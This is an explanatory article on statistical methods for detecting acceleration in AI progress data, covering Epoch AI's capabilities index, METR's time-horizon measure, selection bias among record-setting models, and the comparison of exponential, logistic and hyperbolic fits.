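# Statistical Detection of Acceleration and Structural Breaks in AI Progress Data

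## AI progress data and the statistics needed to read them

Statistical detection of acceleration in AI progress means using time-series methods to decide whether AI systems are improving faster than before or whether an apparent change of pace is due to chance. Acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress on a stated scale. Economists and epidemiologists ask the same question about inflation or case counts, but they usually have long runs of regular observations. Records of AI progress cover only a few years, new observations arrive when companies release models, and researchers have to keep replacing benchmarks as they become too easy for the best models.

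Analysts work with four kinds of series. A benchmark index condenses scores on many tests into one number per model. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Estimates of training efficiency track how much computation developers need to reach a given level of ability. The fourth series is the release dates of new models, which also supply the horizontal axis for the other three.

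### Benchmark indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. A single one makes a poor long-run record, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong models all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale to get round this. The research group Epoch AI applies their approach in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score per model. The formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is

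score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C is the capability of the model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α belongs to the benchmark and sets how sharply scores on it rise with capability. It is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions.

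The idea comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty from the same table of answers. Ho and colleagues used average scores per benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. With this approach, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index.

The formula does not determine the scale's origin or unit, so these have to be chosen. Predicted scores stay the same if 1 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are multiplied by ten and every slope is divided by ten. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and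 93% on a benchmark with WinoGrande's parameters, but 26% and 50% on one with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65. Because the same capability gap produces a difference of 10 percentage points on one test and 24 on the other, raw scores are a poor measure of the pace of progress.

The published ECI uses larger numbers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found a speed-up on three of four measures, made its own mathematics index comparable with the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports more recent ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

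The founding paper drew on 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were empty. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on more than three benchmarks so that the tests overlapped. The fit does not use dates or computing power, so any trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Giving each model a single number hides some specialisation. For example, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are the least certain, because few models have scored well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think these estimates are probably too high.

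### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The method has two steps. In the first, METR has a model attempt each task in its suite several times and fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures. METR (2026), in a review of its modelling assumptions, writes the probability of success as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

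where t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. A task of length t = h gives a probability of one half. METR fits each model separately.

In the second step, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the points. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis are equal multiples, so a straight line means exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates enter only at this step, so the first step does not assume an exponential trend. They treat the method as item response theory with human time as an outside anchor. They also question the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In METR's data, difficulty hardly rises between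 2 and 30 minutes, and allowing for this noticeably changes the horizons of models in that range.

The individual measurements are imprecise. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about eleven times the bottom. That is about three and a half doublings, or between one and two years of progress at the pace METR has measured. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means it repeatedly redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data and records how much the estimate varies.

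METR (2026) then enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimate became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the longest tasks. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had usable times from human testers, and the times for the rest were estimated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Repeated runs add less information than the same number of independent runs would, because their results tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

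Some errors affect estimates of the trend less than estimates of individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error common to all models shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Errors that differ between short and long tasks do change the slope. When METR changed its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models largely overlapped.

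METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite then in use. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks extend the measurement range, but changing the suite partway through a series can itself look like a change in the pace of progress.

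### Training efficiency and release dates

Efficiency estimates are noisier still. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k log F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k is the capability gained per unit of log F, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They first estimated k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained to a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), about 6, each year.

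The plausible range runs from 1 to 50. It is this wide because each family has only four models and k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in k cause large errors in the result. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20. Even a doubling of the true rate would be undetectable in a range this wide.

Release dates have almost no measurement error, but deciding what counts as a release is difficult, since companies publish minor variants and previews alongside their main models. Release dates can also mislead when used in the other series because, as Epoch AI notes, more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

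### Why record-setters are a biased sample

Analysts usually fit trends to a frontier series, the sequence of models that each set a new best score on release. These series are short. METR's first suite yielded 17 record-setting models from 2019 to late 2025, and its second yielded 11 from 2023 on, or about four a year.

Selecting only record scores also biases the frontier series upward. A measured score is the true ability plus an error, and a model enters the series only if its measured score beats every earlier one. Models with positive errors are therefore more likely to enter. Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest of the five scores will overstate the true ability by 1.16 standard deviations on average. With ten companies, the average overstatement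 is 1.54 standard deviations. METR similarly notes that the recorded lengths of its longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates.

If record scores are overstated by a constant amount, the trend line shifts up but its slope doesn't change. If the overstatement grows, because more companies compete at the frontier or because measurements get less precise near the top of a test, the line gets steeper even when the real pace of progress stays the same. A record set partly by luck is also harder for the next model to beat, so a real but modest improvement may go unrecorded. This makes neighbouring errors correlated, whereas the textbook formulas assume that errors are independent and average zero.

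This matters less when the real steps are large, because a model far better than its predecessors would enter the series whatever its error. METR's horizon estimates have historically had errors of about a factor of two in each direction, at least as large as many of the steps between records, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks. One check is to select models without looking at their scores. Epoch AI repeated its analysis on the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its broad conclusions held. METR also does not test every notable model, and reanalysis cannot fill that gap. In 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon estimate.

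### Basic statistical terms

A residual is the distance between an observation and the fitted line. If the line is at 4 hours on a model's release date and METR measures 5 hours, the residual is log₂(5/4), or 0.32 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the model is a little over five weeks ahead of trend.

A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if researchers could collect the data afresh. A 95% interval reaches about two standard errors to each side. Ho and colleagues put frontier progress at 0.55 capability units a year with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67, which implies a standard error of about 0.055. For the slope of a straight line with independent errors,

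standard error = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the typical size of a residual, tᵢ are the release dates and t̄ is their average. The length of the record counts for a great deal. With one model a quarter and residuals of half a doubling, three years of data give a standard error of 0.17 doublings a year, and one year gives 0.9. A recent change of pace is hard to see for this reason, even when it is large.

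A p-value is the probability, if nothing has changed, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Suppose progress is steady and each new model is equally likely to land above or below a known trend line. The probability that five in a row land above it is 1/32, so the p-value is about 0.03. The p-value is not the probability that progress is steady. A frontier series includes only models that set records, and these tend to land above the line, so the true chance of such a run under steady progress is higher than 1/32.

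A false alarm is a signal of change when the underlying trend has not changed. An analyst who declares an acceleration at the first run of five has a 3% chance of a false alarm over five models and a 25% chance over twenty. Ho and colleagues tried a detection rule on simulated data without any acceleration, and it gave false alarms 38% of the time on average.

Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when it is real. Suppose a test detects an acceleration only if the next five models all land above the old trend line. If the acceleration raises each model's chance of doing so to 80%, the test will detect it with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and miss it about two times out of three. When power is this low, a null result is only weak evidence against a change. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had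 only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before seeing the data, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. For the run of five it is 0.33 divided by 0.031, about 10.5. An analyst with a 10% prior for this acceleration (odds of 1 to 9) ends with a posterior of 54% (odds of about 1.2 to 1). The same run had a p-value of 0.03, which many readers would take as much stronger evidence.

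The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a way to compare curves with different numbers of parameters. A more flexible curve never fits its own data worse, so the BIC adds a penalty. For n observations and k parameters, up to a constant,

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where RSS is the sum of the squared residuals, and the lower value wins. Adding a break in slope to a straight line costs two parameters, one for the date and one for the new slope. With 11 record-setters, the broken line has to cut the sum of squared residuals by more than 35% to win. With 100 observations, 9% would be enough.

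## What counts as acceleration and how it depends on the scale

Writers on AI progress use "acceleration" for four patterns. A score can jump once and then rise at its old pace. It can start rising at a faster, constant pace. Its pace can keep increasing year after year. Or it can follow a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, t is time in years and the other letters are constants. Each example shows a score that had been rising by 8 points a year, changes at t = 0, and gains 15 points in the first year after the change.

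| Pattern | Formula after the change | Example: points gained by time t | After 1 year | After 2 years | Pace after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | y = a + d + bt | 7 + 8t | 15 | 23 | 8 a year |
| Change of slope | y = a + (b + c)t | 15t | 15 | 30 | 15 a year |
| Upward curvature | y = a + bt + ct² | 8t + 7t² | 15 | 44 | 36 a year |
| Finite-date divergence | y = a + k/(t₀ − t) | 120t/(15 − 7t) | 15 | 240 | 1,800 a year |

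After a jump, the extra points remain but the pace returns to 8 points a year. After a change of slope, the new pace lasts until something else changes, and with upward curvature the pace keeps rising. The fourth curve reaches infinity after 2.14 years, so it must stop describing the data before then unless the scale can reach infinity. Time horizon can, because an AI that had an even chance of completing human tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. METR gives this as a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially.

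Epoch AI's data show a mixture of the first two patterns. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The reasoning line also starts with a jump, 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026 the steeper slope had added roughly three times as much as the jump. Because the reasoning line is straight, the pace on the ECI rose once and then stayed about the same. The faster pace may not last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models the reasoning gains as a single wave that levels off, which would look like a change of slope until it ended.

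### Straight on one scale, curved on another

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's results and fitted

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. An extra 0.19 units of capability doubles the horizon wherever it starts. Steady progress of 0.55 units a year is therefore exponential growth in hours, with a doubling time of about four months. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an even closer fit for Anthropic's own version of the index. Its R² is above 0.99, on values read off a published plot.

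Epoch AI estimates that one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly 5 points on the published ECI. If the frontier rises by 14 points every year, a time horizon of 1 hour grows to about 7 hours after one year and 48 hours after two. Progress is then linear in ECI points but accelerates in hours, with a gain of 6 hours in the first year and 41 in the second.

The same thing can happen to any rising trend. If z = g(y) is a new scale that keeps every model in the same order, the chain rule gives

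z″ = g″(y)(y′)² + g′(y)y″

where one dash means the rate of change and two dashes the acceleration. The first term depends on the choice of scale and can outweigh the second, so a new scale can turn acceleration into deceleration. It can also remove curvature altogether: replacing each score with the date on which the trend reached it always produces a straight line.

### The argument that capability has no natural scale

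Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this freedom makes it impossible to answer whether general AI capability is accelerating. Lewis reasons that a claim about pace compares differences, so it needs an interval scale, such as Celsius for temperature, on which one extra unit always means the same amount. Claims such as "twice as capable" also need a true zero.

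Test scores give an order, but the next premise is that they do not show how large the differences in ability are. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but is not 50% better.

Indices such as the ECI do assign a spacing to capability levels, but according to Lewis that spacing comes from an assumption. The logistic curve determines how much capability separates a score of 27% from one of 50%, and the model applies the same shape, shifted and stretched, to every benchmark. The data give little reason to prefer this curve, since Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. If each benchmark may have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of capability levels, not the distances between them.

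The last premise is that even a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions would not be a scale for capability in general. Running speed, for example, has exact units and helps a footballer, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to it. If these premises are right, the claim "AI capability has accelerated" is neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone names a scale.

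Epoch AI, by contrast, describes its own index, the ECI, as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It also treats relative changes in slope as real changes of pace. However, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large on the original index as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many users had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that sparse early data might explain the mismatch.

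Lewis accepts that the broad trend would be much the same if another common curve replaced the logistic. The objection is therefore weak against the claim that models have improved a lot, but much stronger against claims about curvature.

### Three replies

One reply is that some measures have natural units. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* makes a similar case against ordinary benchmark scores but objects less to time horizons, because they estimate a real quantity. Lewis answers that hours measure tasks, and that the time people need may grow exponentially with difficulty. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on the same tasks, yet few people would call them ten times as capable.

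Treating hours as a literal measure of progress also has odd consequences. Lewis notes that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, so the step between them is larger than all earlier progress combined. Any exponential curve produces steps like this, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. Hours are still a sound scale for questions about task length, but they do not show how fast usefulness grows because, as METR points out, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

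A more mathematical reply is that any smooth transformation of the scale preserves a change of slope at one date. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports growth of about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. By the chain rule, converting a score y to a new scale g(y) multiplies both slopes at the break by g′(y), so their ratio stays at 1.9. For example, if the time horizon is 10 minutes at the break and doubles every 5 ECI points, it is growing by 11 minutes a year just before the break and 21 just after, which is again a ratio of 1.9.

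The claim is true at the break, but analysts have to estimate slopes from months of data on each side. In this example, the horizon grows by 7 minutes in the year before the break and by 70 in the year after, a ratio of ten. Without a break, it would grow by 7 minutes and then 20, a ratio of three. To recover the 1.9, an analyst must first choose a scale on which the trend is a straight line on each side of the break.

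A jump at the same date as the change in slope also makes the ratio of the slopes depend on the scale, because the two slopes are then measured at different levels. Converting Epoch AI's 4.7-point jump and its slopes of 6 and 14 into hours raises the ratio from 2.3 to about 4.5.

The transformation must also be smooth at the level where the break occurs, and Lewis suspects that the real scales are not smooth there. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's first suite also combined very short software tasks with longer ones. The raw scores start to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks end. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would produce a bend where the two sets meet. The breaks in the ECI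 and time horizons could then reflect the same artefact rather than provide independent evidence of acceleration.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if the models really had started improving faster and the index had measured them correctly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration on the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. If one measure were a smooth transformation of the other, both would break on the same date and by the same ratio. The mismatch must come from noise, differences in the models and tasks covered, or a join in one of the scales.

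The third reply is to check the index against outcomes outside it. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests looking at usage, investment and economic impact. Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because what people will pay for a better model shows what it is worth to them. But these outcomes are only loosely linked to capability. While horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, results from METR's studies of software engineers ranged from a 20% loss of productivity to a heavily qualified 20% gain. External data can show whether something changed at about the same time, but revenue and employment have their own scales.

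In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to build the missing scale from theory. Models have to continue sequences. The difficulty of a sequence is the fewest bits of hint that a small reference model needs to continue it, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the answer. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Across the ten models that also had an ECI score, the correlation between ability and ECI was 0.76.

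A scale with a true zero should give the same ratios between models whichever reference model sets the difficulties. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls to one-third at about 1.8 times the difficulty at which Claude Haiku 4.5's does, with all three reference models. The same ratio between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranges from 1.4 to 2.0, depending on the reference model. Hernández-Orallo tested only 12 models on 51 sequences, with no trend over time. Bits are a logarithm of search effort, so steady progress in bits is exponential progress in search effort, and researchers still have to choose between the two scales.

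### Jolts and the problem of taking differences

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes to look for a positive third derivative of capability, or "jolt". The first derivative is the pace of progress, the second is its acceleration, and the third is the rate at which the acceleration changes. Orban defines two measures of it:

J = C‴/C and J_N = C‴C/(C′C″)

The third derivative is positive even for ordinary exponential growth, so its sign cannot distinguish exponential growth from anything faster. If C = e^(kt) with k > 0, then C‴ = k³e^(kt), which is positive, and J_N is exactly 1. A positive third derivative is neither sufficient nor necessary for doubling times to shrink. Orban acknowledges that it is not sufficient but calls it necessary. The curve C = 1 + t² is a counterexample, because its third derivative is zero but its percentage growth rate rises until t = 1. The direct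 test for shrinking doubling times is whether the second derivative of log C is positive.

Both measures also depend on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary for the ECI. Progress that follows a straight line on the ECI has no jolt, but the same progress measured in hours has a jolt at every point.

Orban tested a detector only on simulated data. The program smoothed artificial series with exponential, logistic or jolting growth, estimated their derivatives, and combined the size, shape and duration of any peaks. It found 95% of true jolts at low noise, 92% at medium noise and 85% at high noise, with false alarm rates of 5%, 8% and 15%. Orban says that validation on real data has to wait for suitable long-run records. The proposed selection criteria require series of five years or more, but few AI benchmarks last that long before they saturate.

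Derivatives are especially hard to estimate from short records because taking differences amplifies noise. Suppose the readings y₁, y₂, y₃, … are evenly spaced and have independent errors with variance σ². The second difference is y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁, and the variance of its error is σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients, or (1 + 4 + 1)σ² = 6σ². The third difference is y₄ − 3y₃ + 3y₂ − y₁, with error variance (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)σ² = 20σ². Its typical error is therefore √20, or about 4.5, times that of a single reading. The factor is smaller when the errors of neighbouring readings are positively correlated, because they partly cancel.

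Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models scatter around their trend line by about 1.2 points. That much scatter would give second differences a typical error of 2.8 points and third differences a typical error of 5.2. If the pace suddenly doubled from 7 to 14 points a year, quarterly readings would show a second difference of only 1.75 points, well below the 2.8-point error.

The best ECI scores at the end of each quarter from December 2024 to June 2026 were 142.7, 144.6, 147.5, 150.0, 155.1, 158.6 and 162.5. Their third differences are −1.3, +3.0, −4.2 and +2.0. Taken literally, these mean that the jolt reversed direction every quarter while the frontier followed a nearly straight line. Noise produces alternating signs like these because independent errors give neighbouring third differences a correlation of −0.75. Smoothing reduces the scatter by averaging nearby readings, but a series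 with only 13 records has few to average.

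## Telling exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth apart

Third differences are too noisy to use on a dozen models, so analysts usually fit complete curves to the record and compare them. For time horizons, the three main candidates are

exponential: H = H₀e^(rt)

logistic: H = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

hyperbolic: H = H₀/(1 − t/T)^q

H is the time horizon at time t, H₀ is its starting value, and r is a growth rate. The logistic curve, or sigmoid, levels off at the ceiling K and reaches K/2 at the midpoint m. The hyperbola reaches infinity at time T, and the exponent q sets how steeply it climbs.

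The curves differ in their relative growth rate, which is the growth per year divided by the current level H. This rate is constant at r for the exponential. For the logistic it is r(1 − H/K), which falls as H approaches the ceiling K, and for the hyperbola it is q/(T − t), which rises as the date of divergence T approaches. While H is small compared with K, or T is still far away, these rates hardly change, so the early part of every curve looks exponential.

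### How long the curves take to separate

The ratio of a logistic curve to the exponential it initially follows is 1/(1 + 2^(−n)), where n is the number of doubling times left before the logistic curve's midpoint. The logistic curve is 11% below the exponential three doubling times before the midpoint, 33% below one doubling time before, and 50% below at the midpoint. If the doubling time is four months, the gap takes a year to grow from 11% to 50%.

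A logistic curve's shortfall from the exponential always equals the share of its ceiling that it has reached. If a model's horizon is 11% below the exponential, the implied ceiling is nine times that horizon, but if it is 33% below, the ceiling is only three times the horizon. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve, because small differences can produce very different ceilings when the data cover only the left side of the curve.

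If hyperbolic growth starts with a four-month doubling time and diverges after four years, then q = 12 ln 2, or about 8.3. The doubling time shrinks by one month every year.

| Time elapsed | Exponential, multiple of start | Hyperbola, multiple of start | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.07 |
| 1 year | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 64 | 319 | 5 |
| 3 years | 512 | about 102,000 | about 200 |

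METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on its enlarged suite runs from about half the estimate to 2.3 times it. A single measurement this imprecise could not distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential before the logistic's midpoint, where the two differ by a factor of two. The hyperbola takes about 17 months to differ from the exponential by the same factor.

Averaging several models removes some of the error, but these gaps are also calculated as if the analyst already knew the exponential's slope. In practice the analyst estimates the slope from the same data, and a slightly different slope removes most of the gap. If half-yearly readings follow the hyperbola exactly for two years, the best-fitting exponential has a doubling time of 2.9 months and is never off by more than a factor of 1.3. If readings follow the logistic curve through the last four doublings before its midpoint, an exponential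 that grows 22% more slowly is off by at most 9%.

### Three ways to score a fit

In-sample error is the average squared distance between a curve and the data used to fit it. It favours flexible curves, because extra parameters can follow noise. It also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% miss adds the same error for every AI model, but in minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds more than 1,000 times as much squared error as a 10% miss on GPT-4's 4 minutes.

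The BIC adds a penalty of ln n for each parameter, and the older Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2. With 11 record-setting models, an extra parameter must cut the squared error by about 20% to be favoured under the BIC and by about 17% under the AIC. Both formulas assume independent errors of equal variance on the chosen scale. If neighbouring errors are correlated, the 11 models hold less information than the formulas assume, and the more complicated curve is selected too often. Before comparing a fit to hours with a fit to log hours, analysts must add 2Σ ln Hᵢ to the log-hours score.

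Out-of-sample error is measured by fitting a curve to early data and scoring it on later data, so it doesn't reward the curve for following noise. But a short record allows only a few such tests, which share much of their data, and the results depend on what happened during the test period. A straight line fitted to the ECI in August 2024 might have described the previous two years perfectly and still mispredicted the score of every reasoning model that followed. A Bayesian analysis, such as Moss's reanalysis of METR's data (cited by Nguyen and Fithian), can at least include uncertainty about the trend in the forecast.

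### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI used out-of-sample error in its April 2026 study of whether capabilities had accelerated. It analysed four metrics: the ECI, the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each by least squares, with y as the score and t as years since the first observation.

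| Curve | Formula | Pace on the fitted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two constant paces, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break, chosen by BIC | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
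| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The curves are named for their shapes on the scale used for fitting. Epoch AI fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so its global linear curve is ordinary exponential growth in hours. Its exponential curve is a double exponential in hours, and its hyperbola diverges much faster than the one in the worked example.

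Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster who updates after every release. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, predicted all the later data, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. The first cut-off was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. At each step, Epoch AI calculated the root mean square error, the typical size of a prediction error, for the next observation and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error in advance as its main measure.

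Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. Two used individual models: one took the record-setters, and the other took the main numbered releases of three large developers. The other two turned the records into daily series, one holding the best score constant between records and the other rising smoothly from one record to the next. The smooth version prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

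Epoch AI tested how firm each ranking was by removing one observation at a time or, for the daily data, a tenth of the series at a time. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best-performing fits. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four metrics. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. However, several other accelerating curves also predicted well on any one metric, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

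The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line performed best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on working under these limits. The short record before reasoning models would also make a break hard to detect.

The six-month test can detect a large change of slope but not a gentle curve. Growing at 14 ECI points a year instead of 6 adds 4 points over six months, more than three times the typical scatter around the reasoning line. If the pace instead starts at 14 and rises steadily to 16 over a year, the rise adds only 0.25 points in the first six months. This would explain why the study found strong evidence of acceleration but could not determine the shape of the curve.

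The reasoning split also relied on the knowledge, available by 2026, that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to give them a separate line. The first cut-offs for time horizons and the ECI came before the first reasoning model, so the earliest rounds could not test that line. Only three non-overlapping six-month windows fit between June 2024 and April 2026.

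Epoch AI points out that the two kinds of model are not clearly separated. Over the same few months, developers used more computation when running models and relied more on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. The split therefore gives an approximate date for the change but does not identify its cause.

The three metrics that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Other work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, METR staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, though one such result shows the level of ability rather than how fast it is improving.

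Later scores are consistent with the reasoning line. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 14 points a year, scores would reach 166 in about October 2026, compared with 157 at the old pace of 6. GPT-6 Astra, which was out by November, scored 166 in Lee's figures.

### The case for a sigmoid

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania take the opposite view in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), arguing that METR's data support a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so by this estimate growth was already slowing. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The units appear to be squared minutes, which would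 make the typical error about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 for the exponential.

They also offer an explanation of why growth might level off. In their second model,

H = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

where b is the ability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time, and r is zero for models without reasoning. The idea is that a new technique brings rapid gains which then run out. Larger models and more data drove the first wave, and reasoning took over as it faded. The fit places the midpoint of the first wave in November 2024 and that of the second in June 2026. Unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives, progress levels off.

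The sigmoid's published error is 27 and the exponential's is 340, but the choice of scale decides which curve fits better. In squared minutes, predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 gives an error of 16, the same as missing GPT-5's by 4 minutes, or 3%. The newest models therefore dominate the total, and a three-parameter curve can get a low error by closely matching only a handful of them. Penalizing extra parameters doesn't correct this. Taken at face value, the published errors give the sigmoid a BIC 35 points lower than the exponential's, even after a penalty of 2.7 for its third parameter.

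The sigmoid also had an advantage because the scoring used squared error in raw time. METR had fitted the exponential to logarithms, whereas Ge, Bastani and Bastani chose the sigmoid's parameters to minimise that error. Their other results show how much this matters. The two-wave model has more parameters than the simple sigmoid, yet its error is 204. A version with flexible spline curves has an error of 512, worse than METR's two-parameter exponential. Both were fitted to AI models' passes and failures, so they did not minimise squared error in raw time either. The errors partly reflect what each fit minimised, and are a poor guide to the shape of the trend.

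Ge, Bastani and Bastani concede much of this. They write that "this comparison is not fair", note that all their errors are in-sample, and call continued exponential growth plausible. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still disclaim any rigorous forecast in its abstract.

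They support the two-wave model with a theorem about a simpler model, in which ability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially, slows down as one component after another passes its midpoint, and finally levels off. However, the logarithm of the product is a sum of logarithms that each bend downwards everywhere, so the doubling time in the simpler model can only get longer.

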